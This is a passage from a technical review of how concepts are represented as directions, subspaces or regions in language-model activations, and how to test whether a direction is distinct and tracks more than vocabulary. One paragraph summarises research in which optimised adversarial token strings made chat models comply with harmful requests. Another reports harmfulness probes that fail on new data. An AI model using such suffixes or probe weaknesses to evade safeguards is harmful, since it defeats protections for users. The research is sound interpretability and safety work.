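where I is the identity matrix and α, the aperture, is a setting. Along a principal direction of R with energy σ, C multiplies an activation by σ / (σ + α⁻²). With α = 1 and energies of 9, 1 and 0.1, the multipliers are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.09, so the activation (2, 2, 2) becomes (1.8, 1.0, 0.18). The usual alternative keeps, say, the top ten directions whole and discards the rest. *A conceptor by any other name* objects that nothing makes the tenth direction essential and the eleventh irrelevant, and describes the directions themselves as having graded membership in the concept.

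Conceptors did much better than adding a vector in early tests, but those tests used older models and tasks with one right answer. In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) steered GPT-J to turn words into their antonyms. Conceptors succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 21% for adding an average activation and 31% for adding an average activation with a background average subtracted. For naming a country's capital, conceptors succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 32% and 64% for the other two methods.

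In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested fuzzier concepts on newer models. They built each conceptor from 100 pairs of opposed sentences and measured how often a classifier scored the steered reply higher for the concept than the unsteered reply. On 500 new prompts, the proportions were as follows.

| Model and method | Sentiment | Political leaning | Depression |
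|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, conceptor | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, better of two single vectors | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, conceptor | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B, better of two single vectors | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

With 500 prompts, each proportion has a standard error of about 0.02, so the gains for sentiment are solid, but those for depression could be chance. The difference-in-means vector was also unusual because it subtracted the mean of random sentences from the mean of both poles together, so the table doesn't compare conceptors with the usual contrast between a concept and its antagonist. The gentler way of applying conceptors gave repetitive or incoherent output in 13% of configurations, compared with 30% and 58% for the two single vectors and 38% for the stronger way of applying conceptors, which usually steered better.

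These conceptors have two further limits for detecting a concept. First, they pool both poles, so swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" would leave C unchanged. C can show that a text is about sentiment, but not whether that sentiment is positive or negative. Second, the results depend heavily on the aperture, α. At α = 10, the setting Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used to measure the size of each concept, the conceptors for Gemma-2-2B kept the equivalent of 196 to 198 directions. The maximum was 200, one per training sentence, so at this setting the measured size depends almost entirely on the number of sentences.

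Researchers can combine conceptors with logical operations, which looks ideal for a concept like confident prose with gaps:

C(A and B) = (C_A⁻¹ + C_B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

But this keeps the directions that two concepts share, which is different from finding texts that show both. If confidence and gaps lie along perpendicular directions, the operation keeps almost nothing, even though many texts have both. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues likewise conclude that it needs overlapping concepts, such as attitudes to abortion and to LGBTQ rights.

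### Regions

A region drops straight lines altogether. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of an image classifier that separates tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Tigers and zebras have stripes, but nothing in the classifier's training requires their two clusters to lie on the same side of a flat boundary. The researchers therefore score an activation h by how close it is to examples with and without the concept:

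ρ(h) = average of κ(h, x) over examples with the concept − average of κ(h, x) over examples without it

where κ shrinks as the distance between h and x grows. With κ equal to e to the power of minus the squared distance, the mismatched replies at (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 0.20 and the well-matched ones −0.20. The region solves the problem that defeated every line. For larger datasets, a support vector classifier draws a similar curved boundary from fewer stored examples.

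Crabbé and van der Schaar compared regions with single vectors by scoring how strongly each class involves a concept. The regions' scores correlated better with human annotations, at 1.00 versus 0.60 on handwritten digits, 0.99 versus 0.74 on heartbeats and 0.86 versus 0.52 on photographs of birds. Part of the gap arises because the region score counts examples inside the region, while the vector score measures how the prediction changes along the vector. When the researchers compared accuracy directly, on a second bird classifier, regions got 89% and single vectors 87%.

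The advantage was largest in layers with few dimensions, where a flat boundary has fewer ways to separate examples. Language models have thousands of dimensions, so the advantage may well be smaller in them. The paper's only test on text was a toy experiment, where a region detected positive adjectives in a small film-review model with 87% accuracy on 60 sentences.

### Signs that call for more than one direction

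The most useful check is to extract the direction separately from different kinds of examples. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) did this for 46 image models. In every model, they found a consistent direction for the change from two to three within each kind of image, whether digits, fingers, dots or spheres. But a direction from one kind aligned with the change in another better than chance in only 47% of cases. For the change from dry to wet, they found a consistent direction within a kind in 98% of cases, and better-than-chance alignment across kinds in 18%. They call this pattern fragmented linearity.

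Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that text is less prone to fragmentation because a shared word such as "old" connects old coins with old buildings. A wordless concept lacks that connection, so fragmentation is a particular risk. It is somewhat reassuring that the directions Scherbakov and colleagues extracted varied less with genre or language than with the model that wrote the text. For a new concept, a researcher could compare the cosine between directions from essays and from emails with the cosine between directions from two samples of essays. If the first is much lower, the concept needs a separate direction for each kind of text.

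A second sign is that a curved classifier clearly beats a linear one on unseen texts, though this is weaker evidence about the model. In the example of mismatched replies, a curved classifier succeeds even if the model represents only the difficulty and the length and never computes how they compare. The more flexible the classifier, the more of the concept it may be computing itself. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that single vectors steer about as well as conceptors when one principal direction dominates the activations, so a richer shape adds little in that case.

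Richer shapes are also harder to work with. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a direction takes up 16 kilobytes and a conceptor 67 megabytes, and Postmus and Abreu note that conceptors need more examples. A curved region has no single direction to compare with its neighbours, add to an activation or translate into words. If one direction isn't enough for a wordless concept, the simplest next step is usually to use two or three, each with its own description. A monitor for confident prose that covers gaps in an argument could use one direction for confidence and another for gaps, and flag a text only when both scores are high. If it flagged a sound proof, the researcher could see which score was wrong.

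## Testing whether the direction is distinct from its neighbours

A monitor that combines a direction for confidence with one for gaps works only if the two measure different things. Researchers often use "separable" and "distinct" for several properties of concepts, and a concept can have one without the others.

### Senses of separability

In the most common sense, a concept is separable if a classifier can distinguish texts that show it from texts that don't, as measured by the AUROC. Two directions are distinct in a statistical sense if they differ by more than the error in estimating them.

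Park, Choe and Veitch call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. The change from English to French and the change from English to Russian are not, because a word can't become French and Russian at once. Moving an activation along a good direction for a concept should make that concept more likely without changing the probability of any concept causally separable from it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this property causal selectivity.

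Accurate classification doesn't show that a direction is distinct from its neighbours. A direction 60 degrees from the ideal one can still classify perfectly, so the direction for empathy may sort warm stories from cold ones about as well as the direction for warmth does. A distinct direction can also classify poorly. Suppose the average score is 0.2 higher for texts with a concept than for texts without it, and the standard deviation within each group is 1. The AUROC is then only 0.56. Collecting more texts makes the estimated direction more precise, until it differs from every neighbour by more than the estimation error, but the AUROC stays at 0.56.

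Directions for causally separable concepts can also overlap, if the concepts tend to occur together in the texts. Suppose that activations have one number for language (1 for French, 0 for English) and one for gender (1 for male, 0 for female), and that 80% of the French texts but 50% of the English ones are about men. The difference in means is

(1, 0.8) − (0, 0.5) = (1, 0.3)

which has a cosine of 0.29 with the gender direction. Park and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on such texts would absorb the same correlation. Conversely, the changes from English to French and from English to Russian may have clearly different directions and accurate classifiers, although they aren't causally separable.

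Confidence and gaps are causally separable, because both confident and hesitant prose can have gaps or lack them. But the concept of confident prose that covers gaps is not causally separable from confidence, because hesitant prose can't be an example of it. The direction for this concept should therefore overlap with the direction for confidence, and a researcher who required the two to be perpendicular would reject it for the wrong reason. Concepts that no single word expresses will often overlap with others in this way, because their descriptions tend to combine several simpler concepts.

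### Comparing neighbours with estimation noise

Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether their 1,036 directions are statistically distinct. In Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth against coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with empathy against indifference, 0.887 with emotional availability against withdrawal, and 0.850 with care against harm. The values then decline gradually, with no gap that would mark off a cluster, and the median over all the other concepts is 0.163. A cosine of 0.943 could mean that warmth and empathy are closely related concepts, or that the two directions are noisy estimates of the same direction.

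The researchers split each concept's stories into two halves of 500 and extracted a direction from each. The cosine between the two directions shows how well the concept's direction reproduces, and they adjusted it to reflect the full set of stories. They also measured each concept's cosine with its nearest neighbour across halves, so that noise from a shared sample couldn't make the neighbours look more alike. They then converted the cosines into sine distances, √(1 − cosine²). For every concept in all three models, the distance to the nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the noise.

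The figures for warmth give an idea of the sizes involved:

distance from warmth to empathy: √(1 − 0.943²) = 0.33

distance between two estimates of one concept: √(1 − 0.994²) = 0.11

The ratio is about 3, but this is only an illustration. The 0.943 is for one pair of concepts, while 0.994 is a median over all of them, and the calculation omits the adjustment to the full set. That adjustment would raise the ratio, perhaps to about 4, because doubling the number of stories reduces the noise.

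The comparison with noise is especially important for small samples, because noise makes directions look less alike. With eight stories per side, two estimates of the same direction have a cosine of only about 0.43. If the warmth and empathy directions are equally noisy, their expected cosine would be 0.943 × 0.43 = 0.41. A researcher who saw only that figure would think they were quite different concepts.

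However, the test covers only the noise from drawing different stories from the same pool. The directions from the two writing models' stories have a cosine of about 0.87, or a sine distance of 0.49, which is larger than the 0.33 between warmth and empathy. Warmth and empathy may still be distinct, because changing the writing model may shift both directions in the same way and leave them just as far apart. A stricter test would check whether the warmth direction from one model's stories is closer to the warmth direction or the empathy direction from the other's.

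### Distinct directions with similar readings

The warmth and empathy directions could give almost the same readings even if a researcher knew both exactly. An activation of length 10 that points purely along warmth has a projection of 9.43 onto empathy. A high empathy score therefore can't show by itself that a text is about empathy, as Scherbakov and colleagues concede.

Their experiments on attacks against chat models suggest how this happens. They took 520 harmful requests and added short strings of seemingly meaningless tokens, optimised to make the model comply. In Qwen3-8B, the average activation just before the reply moved towards the directions for fulfilling harmful requests in cipher (by 0.193 in cosine), helping with bioweapons (0.190) and disclosing secrets in role-play (0.184). The requests covered many kinds of harm and can't all have involved ciphers, bioweapons and role-play,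 so the three directions probably share a component for giving in to harmful requests.

One remedy is to remove the shared part. If w and e are the directions for warmth and empathy, both of length 1, the remainder is

r = w − 0.943e

which has a length of 0.33. After scaling r to length 1, the activation of length 10 along warmth scores 3.3 on it, while an activation along empathy scores 0. The remainder distinguishes the two concepts, but its signal is only a third as strong. It is also harder to estimate. If the noise in the two directions is independent, two estimates of r from 500 stories per side should have a cosine of about 0.91, compared with 0.994 for the full direction.

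Steering could test whether the directions have separate effects, but only if the replies are also scored for the neighbouring concepts. In Scherbakov and colleagues' steering experiments, a language model rated each reply for the target concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency. These ratings can show that steering towards warmth makes replies warmer, but not whether it also makes them more empathetic. It may well do so, because adding three units along the warmth direction raises the projection onto the empathy direction by 2.8. A test of causal selectivity would rate the same replies for warmth, empathy and a few concepts that should not change.

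### Broad patterns shared by many concepts

The overlap between warmth and empathy is part of a larger pattern. Scherbakov and colleagues looked for a small set of perpendicular directions, called modes, that account for most of their 1,036 concept directions. A mode's share of the energy is the average squared cosine between the concept directions and the mode. If the shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, the effective number of modes is

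1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Four equal modes give 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give only 1.9. For Qwen3-8B at layer 25, the result was 10.3. Six modes carried 64% of the energy, but it took 46 to reach 90%, so the concepts don't simply lie in a space of ten dimensions. The same six leading modes appeared in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Mode | Share of energy | Example of a strongly aligned pair |
|---|---|---|
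| Valence (good or bad) | 22.8% | earning trust vs breaking trust |
| Order and boundaries | 12.6% | protocols vs improvisation |
| Authenticity | 10.0% | authenticity vs inauthenticity |
| Self-expansion | 6.2% | influence-seeking vs influence-avoidance |
| Epistemic humility | 5.8% | admitting uncertainty vs feigning certainty |
| Traditionalism | 3.7% | conformity vs independence |

To check their interpretation of the leading mode, the researchers computed a sentiment direction from Amazon reviews by subtracting the average activation on one-star reviews from the average on five-star reviews. In the middle layers, this direction had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average concept direction, which closely follows the leading mode. That is well above chance, but ordinary sentiment leaves most of the mode unexplained. The leading modes probably also depend on the choice of concepts. The 1,036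 pairs concern AI safety and alignment, and many have a desirable and an undesirable side, so pairs about shapes or materials might well have different leading modes.

A wordless concept could have a direction of its own or just be a new mixture of familiar ones. Being largely a mixture is normal, even for concepts with ordinary names. The median concept in the set, which includes many such concepts, has about two thirds of its energy (squared length) in the six leading modes. The remaining third corresponds to a component 0.58 times as long as the full direction, which is plenty to distinguish concepts with similar mixtures.

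The direction for "smooth confident prose over cracks" may lie mostly along epistemic humility, since it behaved like a measure of uncertainty on mathematics problems. A researcher could subtract its projections onto the six modes and test whether the remainder distinguishes confident texts with gaps from confident texts without them. If it did, the model would represent something about gaps that the broad modes miss. If it didn't, the full direction might still be a useful mixture, for example of high confidence and low care, but it would make the same mistakes as any detector based on those broad traits.

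The concepts are arranged very similarly across models. Because each model has its own coordinates, Scherbakov and colleagues listed each concept's cosines with the other 1,035 concepts and compared these lists between models. The median Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists are ranked, was 0.987. It was above 0.994 for "active listening" and "setting boundaries", but 0.896 for "working backward from the goal" and 0.868 for "exact closed-form solution". The concepts with lower correlations concern how someone reasons, as hidden gaps do, so a direction for hidden gaps may transfer slightly less well between models.

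Because the three models agree, a concept's neighbours are unlikely to be a peculiarity of one model. But all three were given the same stories, so any fault in the stories would affect all of them. For example, if the models that wrote the stories made every character who hides a gap sound confident, the concept would appear close to confidence in all three.

### What a cosine between concepts means

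These comparisons all use the cosine, which depends on the model's choice of coordinates. Park and colleagues showed this for the last layer, where the model multiplies an activation by the numbers stored for each token. Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) among the stored numbers, and we replace every stored pair (a, b) by (a + b, b). The directions become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.71. If we also replace every activation (x, y) by (x, y − x), all the products stay the same, so the model makes the same predictions as before. Training depends only on the predictions, so it gives no reason to prefer one cosine over the other.

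Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product, a replacement for the ordinary dot product under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. They derive a usable formula by assuming that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, its values on two causally separable concepts are uncorrelated. Knowing that the word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The formula is

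⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the stored numbers over the whole vocabulary. If the numbers in the example were originally uncorrelated with variance 1, their covariance matrix after the change has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the inverse by (1, 1) gives (0, 1), whose dot product with (1, 0) is 0. The causal inner product thus gives the same answer in both versions.

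This solution doesn't carry over directly to the middle layers, where researchers extract most concept directions. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the causal inner product applies to the fixed list of output tokens and proposes an alternative for internal activations. But the alternative is defined so that different basic units of representation are perpendicular, so finding them perpendicular by that measure would be no evidence that they are distinct. Nguyen and Leng tried scaling differences between activations by the vocabulary's covariance, which is easy to compute but assumes that activations inside the model share the vocabulary's geometry.

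A difference in means doesn't have this problem, because subtraction works in any coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers need an inner product only when they compare directions by angle. They also show that such comparisons are less reliable in some parts of a model than in others. Inside the attention mechanism, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, researchers could stretch or skew two sets of vectors in compensating ways without changing the model's output, so angles within either set are arbitrary. This particular change doesn't affect the activations that pass from layer to layer, which Scherbakov and colleagues used. Even for those activations, comparing a cosine with others from the same layer is safer than applying a fixed threshold.

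Another objection is that directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular by default. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicular patterns reported under the causal inner product appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't.

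Hierarchies seemed to offer a stronger test. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being about an animal. Lee and colleagues describe the reply based on this work: the step from "animal" to "mammal" is nearly perpendicular to the direction for "animal", whereas replacing "animal" with a random direction r does not give a perpendicular result. They respond that the contrast is mostly trivial. The direction m for "mammal" is nearly perpendicular to r, so

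(m − r) · r = m · r − r · r ≈ −|r|²

which can't be zero, whatever the concepts mean.

Nested groups of words can also produce the perpendicular result when the groups are meaningless. Take any four words whose vectors are mutually perpendicular and have length 1. The average of all four is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and the average of the first two is (½, ½, 0, 0). Subtracting the first average from the second gives (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is perpendicular to the average of all four. Park, Choe and colleagues used a more elaborate estimate than a plain average, but the example shows why a hierarchy test needs meaningless nested groups as a control.

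Pairs of directions that are not perpendicular are more informative. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the causal inner product to the 28 contrasts between eight Germanic and Romance languages in three models. Most pairs of contrasts that shared no language were nearly perpendicular. Because this can happen by default in large spaces, the researchers concentrated on the exceptions, which followed known relationships between languages. In Qwen3-4B, for example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese also partly distinguished French from Spanish texts. They conclude that the languages are largely separable but not independent.

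The cosine of 0.943 between warmth and empathy is evidence of a real relation, and even the median of 0.163 is about ten times what random directions would give. But low cosines with all known concepts are not evidence that a direction represents a new concept, because a direction of pure noise would also be nearly perpendicular to all of them.

### Containment and leakage

Classifiers can test distinctness without relying on angles. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) split each activation into a part inside a concept's direction or subspace and a part outside it, then train classifiers on each part. Retention is how accurately the inside part predicts the concept, and leakage is how accurately the outside part does. For a second concept, purity is the error in predicting it from the inside part, and interference is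 the error in predicting it from the outside part. A well-isolated direction has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference.

They tried this on short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions, using activations from BERT, an older language model. Always guessing the more common gender was right 53.5% of the time, while a classifier using the whole activation was right 99.1%.

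| How researchers found the gender direction | Retention | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a linear classifier | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Covariance with the labels | 99.1% | 58.6% |
| LEACE, a method for erasing concepts | 99.3% | 58.6% |

All three directions predicted gender almost perfectly. But removing the classifier's direction left nearly all the information about gender in place, so it can't be the only direction that represents gender. This happens when a model stores the same information more than once. If the first two numbers of an activation are both 1 for men and both −1 for women, the direction (1, 0) predicts gender perfectly, but removing it leaves the second number, which predicts gender just as well. For a concept with two values, the covariance method gives the same direction as a difference in means. In this example that direction is (2, 2), and removing it leaves no information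 about gender.

A difference in means does not always have this advantage. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, it had a retention of only 72.9% and a leakage of 67.8%. High leakage is a particular problem when we identify a wordless concept by its neighbours, because another direction might detect the concept equally well but have different neighbours.

The results for professions show that testing only the gender direction isn't enough, because it can make gender look better isolated than it is. With LEACE, the gender direction revealed nothing about profession, and removing it raised the error in predicting professions only from 25.3% to 26.5%. But removing the subspace for professions raised the error in predicting gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. A subspace for 28 professions can easily include information about gender, even though a single direction is too small to reveal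 much about 28 professions.

The framework has so far covered only concepts with discrete labels, though Naowarat and colleagues suggest using regression for continuous ones. For a fuzzy concept, a researcher could replace the labels with people's ratings and measure how well each part of the activation predicts them. To test a direction for gaps against one for confidence, the researcher would need texts with all four combinations of high or low confidence and many or few gaps, and separate texts for extracting the directions, training the classifiers and testing them. LEACE is guaranteed to have no leakage on the texts used to fit it, but on new biographies its leakage was 58.6%, above the 53.5% for guessing. If the projection onto the direction for gaps predicted people's ratings of confidence, the monitor's two scores would not be separate measurements.

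## Testing whether the direction tracks more than typical words

A direction can be distinct from all its neighbours and still track a concept's typical words rather than the concept itself. Stories about admitting an error contain "sorry" far more often than stories about hiding one, so a direction extracted from these stories might respond to apologetic vocabulary and little else. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) describes the same problem for anger. If a probe responds to "I am furious", the model may have detected anger or only the word "furious". Even a concept that no single word expresses has typical words that a probe can respond to. Confident prose that covers gaps, for example, probably contains more than its share of "clearly" and "obviously".

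### What word counts achieve alone

Scherbakov and colleagues tested how well words alone distinguish the two sides of each pair. They turned each of a pair's 400 English stories into a list of weighted counts of its words and two-word phrases, then computed a difference in means from these lists instead of activations. The pair's lexical separability is the AUROC of this difference in means on stories not used to compute it. The median over all 1,036 pairs was 0.986, and 92% of pairs were above 0.90. Leaving out 107 common function words, such as "the" and "to", lowered the median only to 0.984. In the pair about errors, for example, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one.

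Directions computed from activations do about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.985 to 0.997 for 128 stories per side. A high AUROC on such stories is therefore not evidence that a direction captures more than vocabulary.

Even when texts leave out a concept's name, their other words can still identify it. For the median pair in this corpus, no story contains the name of its own side. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting named concepts and steering towards them, likewise instructs the model that writes its texts to avoid copying words from the concept's definition. Even so, *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that a word-count classifier reaches a mean AUROC of 0.931 on this benchmark, compared with 0.946 for methods that fit a direction to labelled activations.

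*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows how a probe that relies on surface cues can fail. The researchers trained classifiers on activations to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and accuracy was above 98% for every combination of model and dataset. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases exceeded 95% in most cases. On two collections of harmful requests not used in training, the activation classifiers' accuracy fell below 45%, and in one case to zero. These classifiers also labeled as harmful 40 to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

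The form of the requests was a problem as well as their words. When Wang and colleagues made harmful requests harmless but kept their structure, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread" in "How to make a bomb", the classifiers still flagged most of them. After GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100%. The original harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so they differed in form as well as content. The matched stories that Scherbakov and colleagues used reduce this problem because both sides share a setup and a genre, but they still differ in their typical words.

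### Masking the most typical words

One check is to remove the typical words and see whether the direction changes. Scherbakov and colleagues did this for ten pairs that covered a wide range of lexical separability. They took the 30 words that most favoured each side over the other, replaced every occurrence with a generic noun such as "thing" or "place", and extracted the direction again in Qwen3-8B. Eight of the ten new directions had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original. The cosine was 0.91 for "universalism" and 0.78 for "utilitarian push". When they replaced 60 other words instead, all ten cosines were 0.98 or above.

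Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that most of these directions capture the concept and not only its characteristic vocabulary. But masking 60 words leaves most of the vocabulary in place. If "sorry" disappears, "regret" and "my fault" may remain. Suppose that a direction consisted of nothing but vocabulary, as the sum of 600 perpendicular contributions of equal size, one for each typical word. Removing 60 of them would leave 540, and the cosine between the old and new directions would be

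√(540/600) = 0.95

A direction that tracks only words could therefore pass this test. The most typical words probably contribute more than the others, which would lower the figure, but nobody knows by how much. Scherbakov and colleagues don't report the lexical separability of the masked stories, which is needed to interpret the result. A stable direction would be strong evidence of tracking more than words if the AUROC from word counts had dropped to 0.6, but weak evidence if it were still 0.95.

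A cosine of 0.94 can also reflect a meaningful change, since the directions for warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.943. For some of these pairs, masking moved the direction about as far as these two neighbouring concepts are from each other.

The result for "utilitarian push" may be because typical words account for much of the original direction, or because masking removed the content along with the words. The name presumably refers to the dilemma of pushing one person off a bridge to save five, and a story about that is hard to follow if generic nouns replace its key words. Researchers who mask words should check that a reader can still tell which side a masked story belongs to.

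Scherbakov and colleagues also examined which words a reading depends on. They scored each word by how typical it is of one side or the other, and correlated these scores with the projections of 3.3 million story tokens in Qwen3-8B. The correlation between a token's projection and its own word's score fell from 0.36 near the first layer to 0.075 at the output. The correlation with the scores of the words before it was 0.44 at layer 22. In the middle layers, punctuation marks gave clearer readings than content words. The direction therefore doesn't respond only where a typical word occurs, and the reading at a full stop reflects the preceding text. That reading could still be a running tally of typical words, however. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a related reason for caution, which is that wording may still influence a model's middle layers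 even where a linear classifier finds it harder to recover the token itself.

### Pairs whose sides share a vocabulary

The most informative pairs are those that word counts separate poorly. Self-preservation against selflessness has a lexical separability of only 0.62, and its direction kept a cosine of 0.96 after masking. Lexical separability is 0.72 for egoism against altruism and 0.83 for truthfulness against lying. If a direction distinguishes egoists from altruists almost perfectly, vocabulary can't explain much of it. It is unclear whether the direction does so, because Scherbakov and colleagues report AUROC only as medians over all pairs. A table of lexical separability and AUROC for the 50 least separable pairs would be more useful than the median over all 1,036.

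These directions are also harder to estimate. The pairs truthfulness against lying, egoism against altruism, loyalty against betrayal, and goal alignment against goal misgeneralisation are among the slowest 5% to converge in all three models. Across all pairs, how similar the two sides' word frequencies are predicts how well independently extracted directions agree, with a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.65. This similarity alone distinguishes the 52 slowest pairs from the 52 fastest almost without error.

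The correlation could arise because typical words supply much of the signal that makes the other directions stable, or because concepts whose two sides use the same words are subtler and produce smaller differences in activations. In either case, a researcher who removes vocabulary differences from the stories should expect to need more stories.

For some concepts, a researcher can construct texts on which word counts are certain to fail. Take four short arguments, each with the same confident "clearly":

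| | Sound | Has a gap |
|---|---|---|
| First version | x is a positive number and x² = 9, so clearly x = 3 | x is a whole number and x² = 9, so clearly x = 3 |
| Second version | x is a whole number between 2.5 and 3.5, so clearly x = 3 | x is a positive number between 2.5 and 3.5, so clearly x = 3 |

In the first argument with a gap, x could be −3, and in the second it could be 2.7. Every word and every two-word phrase occurs equally often in the two columns. Suppose a classifier adds up a weight for each word and phrase. If the parts about x being positive or whole contribute a and b, and the parts about the square and the interval contribute c and d, the sound arguments score a + c and b + d, and the arguments with a gap score b + c and a + d, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights are.

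This is the same exclusive-or pattern as in the example of mismatched replies, so a direction can separate the columns only if the model has already combined the premises. If a direction for hidden gaps correctly classified hundreds of new arguments of this kind, single words or short phrases could not explain its success. The arguments would have to vary in subject, so that a few facts about numbers wouldn't be enough to classify them.

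### Texts that avoid or mislead the word counts

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) took a similar approach to emotions, though with less strict control of vocabulary. It used 96 short scenes that evoke an emotion without naming it, and 96 neutral counterparts. In one rage scene, a man finds that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed the withdrawal forms. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by four per cent and the brother only co-signed the original account. Linear classifiers trained on activations distinguished emotional from neutral scenes with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six models tested. The classifiers gave vivid scenes without human stakes an average score of 0.04, compared with 0.999 for the emotional ones, so they weren't just detecting rich description.

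Identifying which of eight emotions a scene evokes was harder in texts without emotion words than in texts that name the emotion. The AUROC was 1.1 to 1.9% lower in the models with eight or nine billion parameters, and 4.6 to 6.7% lower in those with one billion. Keeman concludes that the models detect emotional significance without keywords but partly rely on keywords to identify the emotion.

However, even without keywords, a text's other words can indicate the emotion. A later set of 192 such scenes contains no emotion labels, yet VADER, a program that scores sentiment from a word list, rated the emotional scenes significantly differently from the neutral ones. The difference came from words that described the situations, such as "withdrawal" in the financial scenes and "died" in the medical ones. Keeman checked the scenes with two word lists and an existing emotion classifier, none of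 which had been trained on the scenes. A word-count classifier trained on the same scenes as the probe would be a fairer comparison, because it could learn to associate an empty account with rage. Extracting the direction from ordinary stories and applying it unchanged to the scenes would also help, since a classifier trained on the scenes can learn their situational vocabulary.

Texts with misleading words are a harder test than texts with the telltale words removed. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a user's query calls for. The classifiers identified the targeted property in 79% of 220 queries written with deceptive wording. Across the three properties, they beat a word-count classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points. Together with the failures that Wang and colleagues found, these results suggest that activations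 can contain more than surface cues, but that a probe doesn't necessarily use the additional information.

A test can also keep the words fixed while changing the situation. Scherbakov and colleagues gave models the message "I feel really great right now, I just took 1,000 mg of Tylenol", followed by a request for more, and gradually raised the dose to 9,000 mg. They did the same with cough syrup and ibuprofen, and used a matching message about the number of steps walked as a control. In all three models, the values along the plotted directions rose with the dose but barely changed with the number of steps. Differences in word choice can't produce this result. However, they had picked the two directions in each model with the largest contrast between drugs and steps, so some contrast was guaranteed. The experiment shows that a few of the 1,036 directions can respond to what a number implies,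 but the evidence would be stronger if they had chosen the directions in advance.

### New languages, genres and writers

A direction that depends on particular words should fail on texts that use different ones. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark for ways of averaging activations, requires every concept to appear in at least three subject domains, so that one domain's jargon can't be mistaken for the concept. Scherbakov and colleagues went further by extracting a direction from all but one group of stories, testing it on the group left out, and repeating this for each group.

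| Group left out | Median AUROC on that group | Median cosine with a direction from that group alone |
|---|---|---|
| One of five languages | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
| One of ten genres | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
| One of two writing models | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

A list of English, Russian, Spanish and German words could not classify Mandarin stories, so the directions can't depend on spelling. They could still depend on word meanings. If a multilingual model represents "sorry" and the German "Entschuldigung" in much the same way, a direction for apologetic vocabulary would transfer between languages too. The test is also weak evidence about text written by people, because the same two models wrote the stories in every language from the same descriptions.

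Mandarin is a partial exception. In Qwen3-8B, the difference between a concept story and its antagonist can be used to distinguish Mandarin from the other four languages with a median AUROC of 0.942, and the figures for Llama and Gemma are higher. The Mandarin differences are offset from the others by a small amount, 9 to 12% of the length of the full direction in the middle layers. This offset is already present in the embedding layer, and much of it is shared between concepts. This suggests that a modest part of each direction depends on the language rather than the concept.

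The tokens that a direction promotes differ greatly between models, even when the models process identical stories. Scherbakov and colleagues listed the 20 tokens that each direction promotes most and measured the overlap between models as the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists. The average overlap was 0.028, which is about one shared token per pair of lists (1/39, or 0.026). Unrelated concepts had an overlap of only 0.001. Many promoted tokens are word fragments or come from other languages, and the overlap rises to 0.055 when only English content words are counted.

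This low overlap counts against the idea that a direction is a fixed list of words, especially since the same models agree closely on which concepts are neighbours. In Qwen3-8B, the direction for cooperation also promotes the Korean *hamkke* ("together") and the Japanese *o-tagai* ("mutually"), although the stories contained neither language. However, the method for listing promoted words can be unreliable in the middle layers, and the models have different vocabularies, so some of the low overlap may not reflect differences between the directions.

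### Finding the concept in real text

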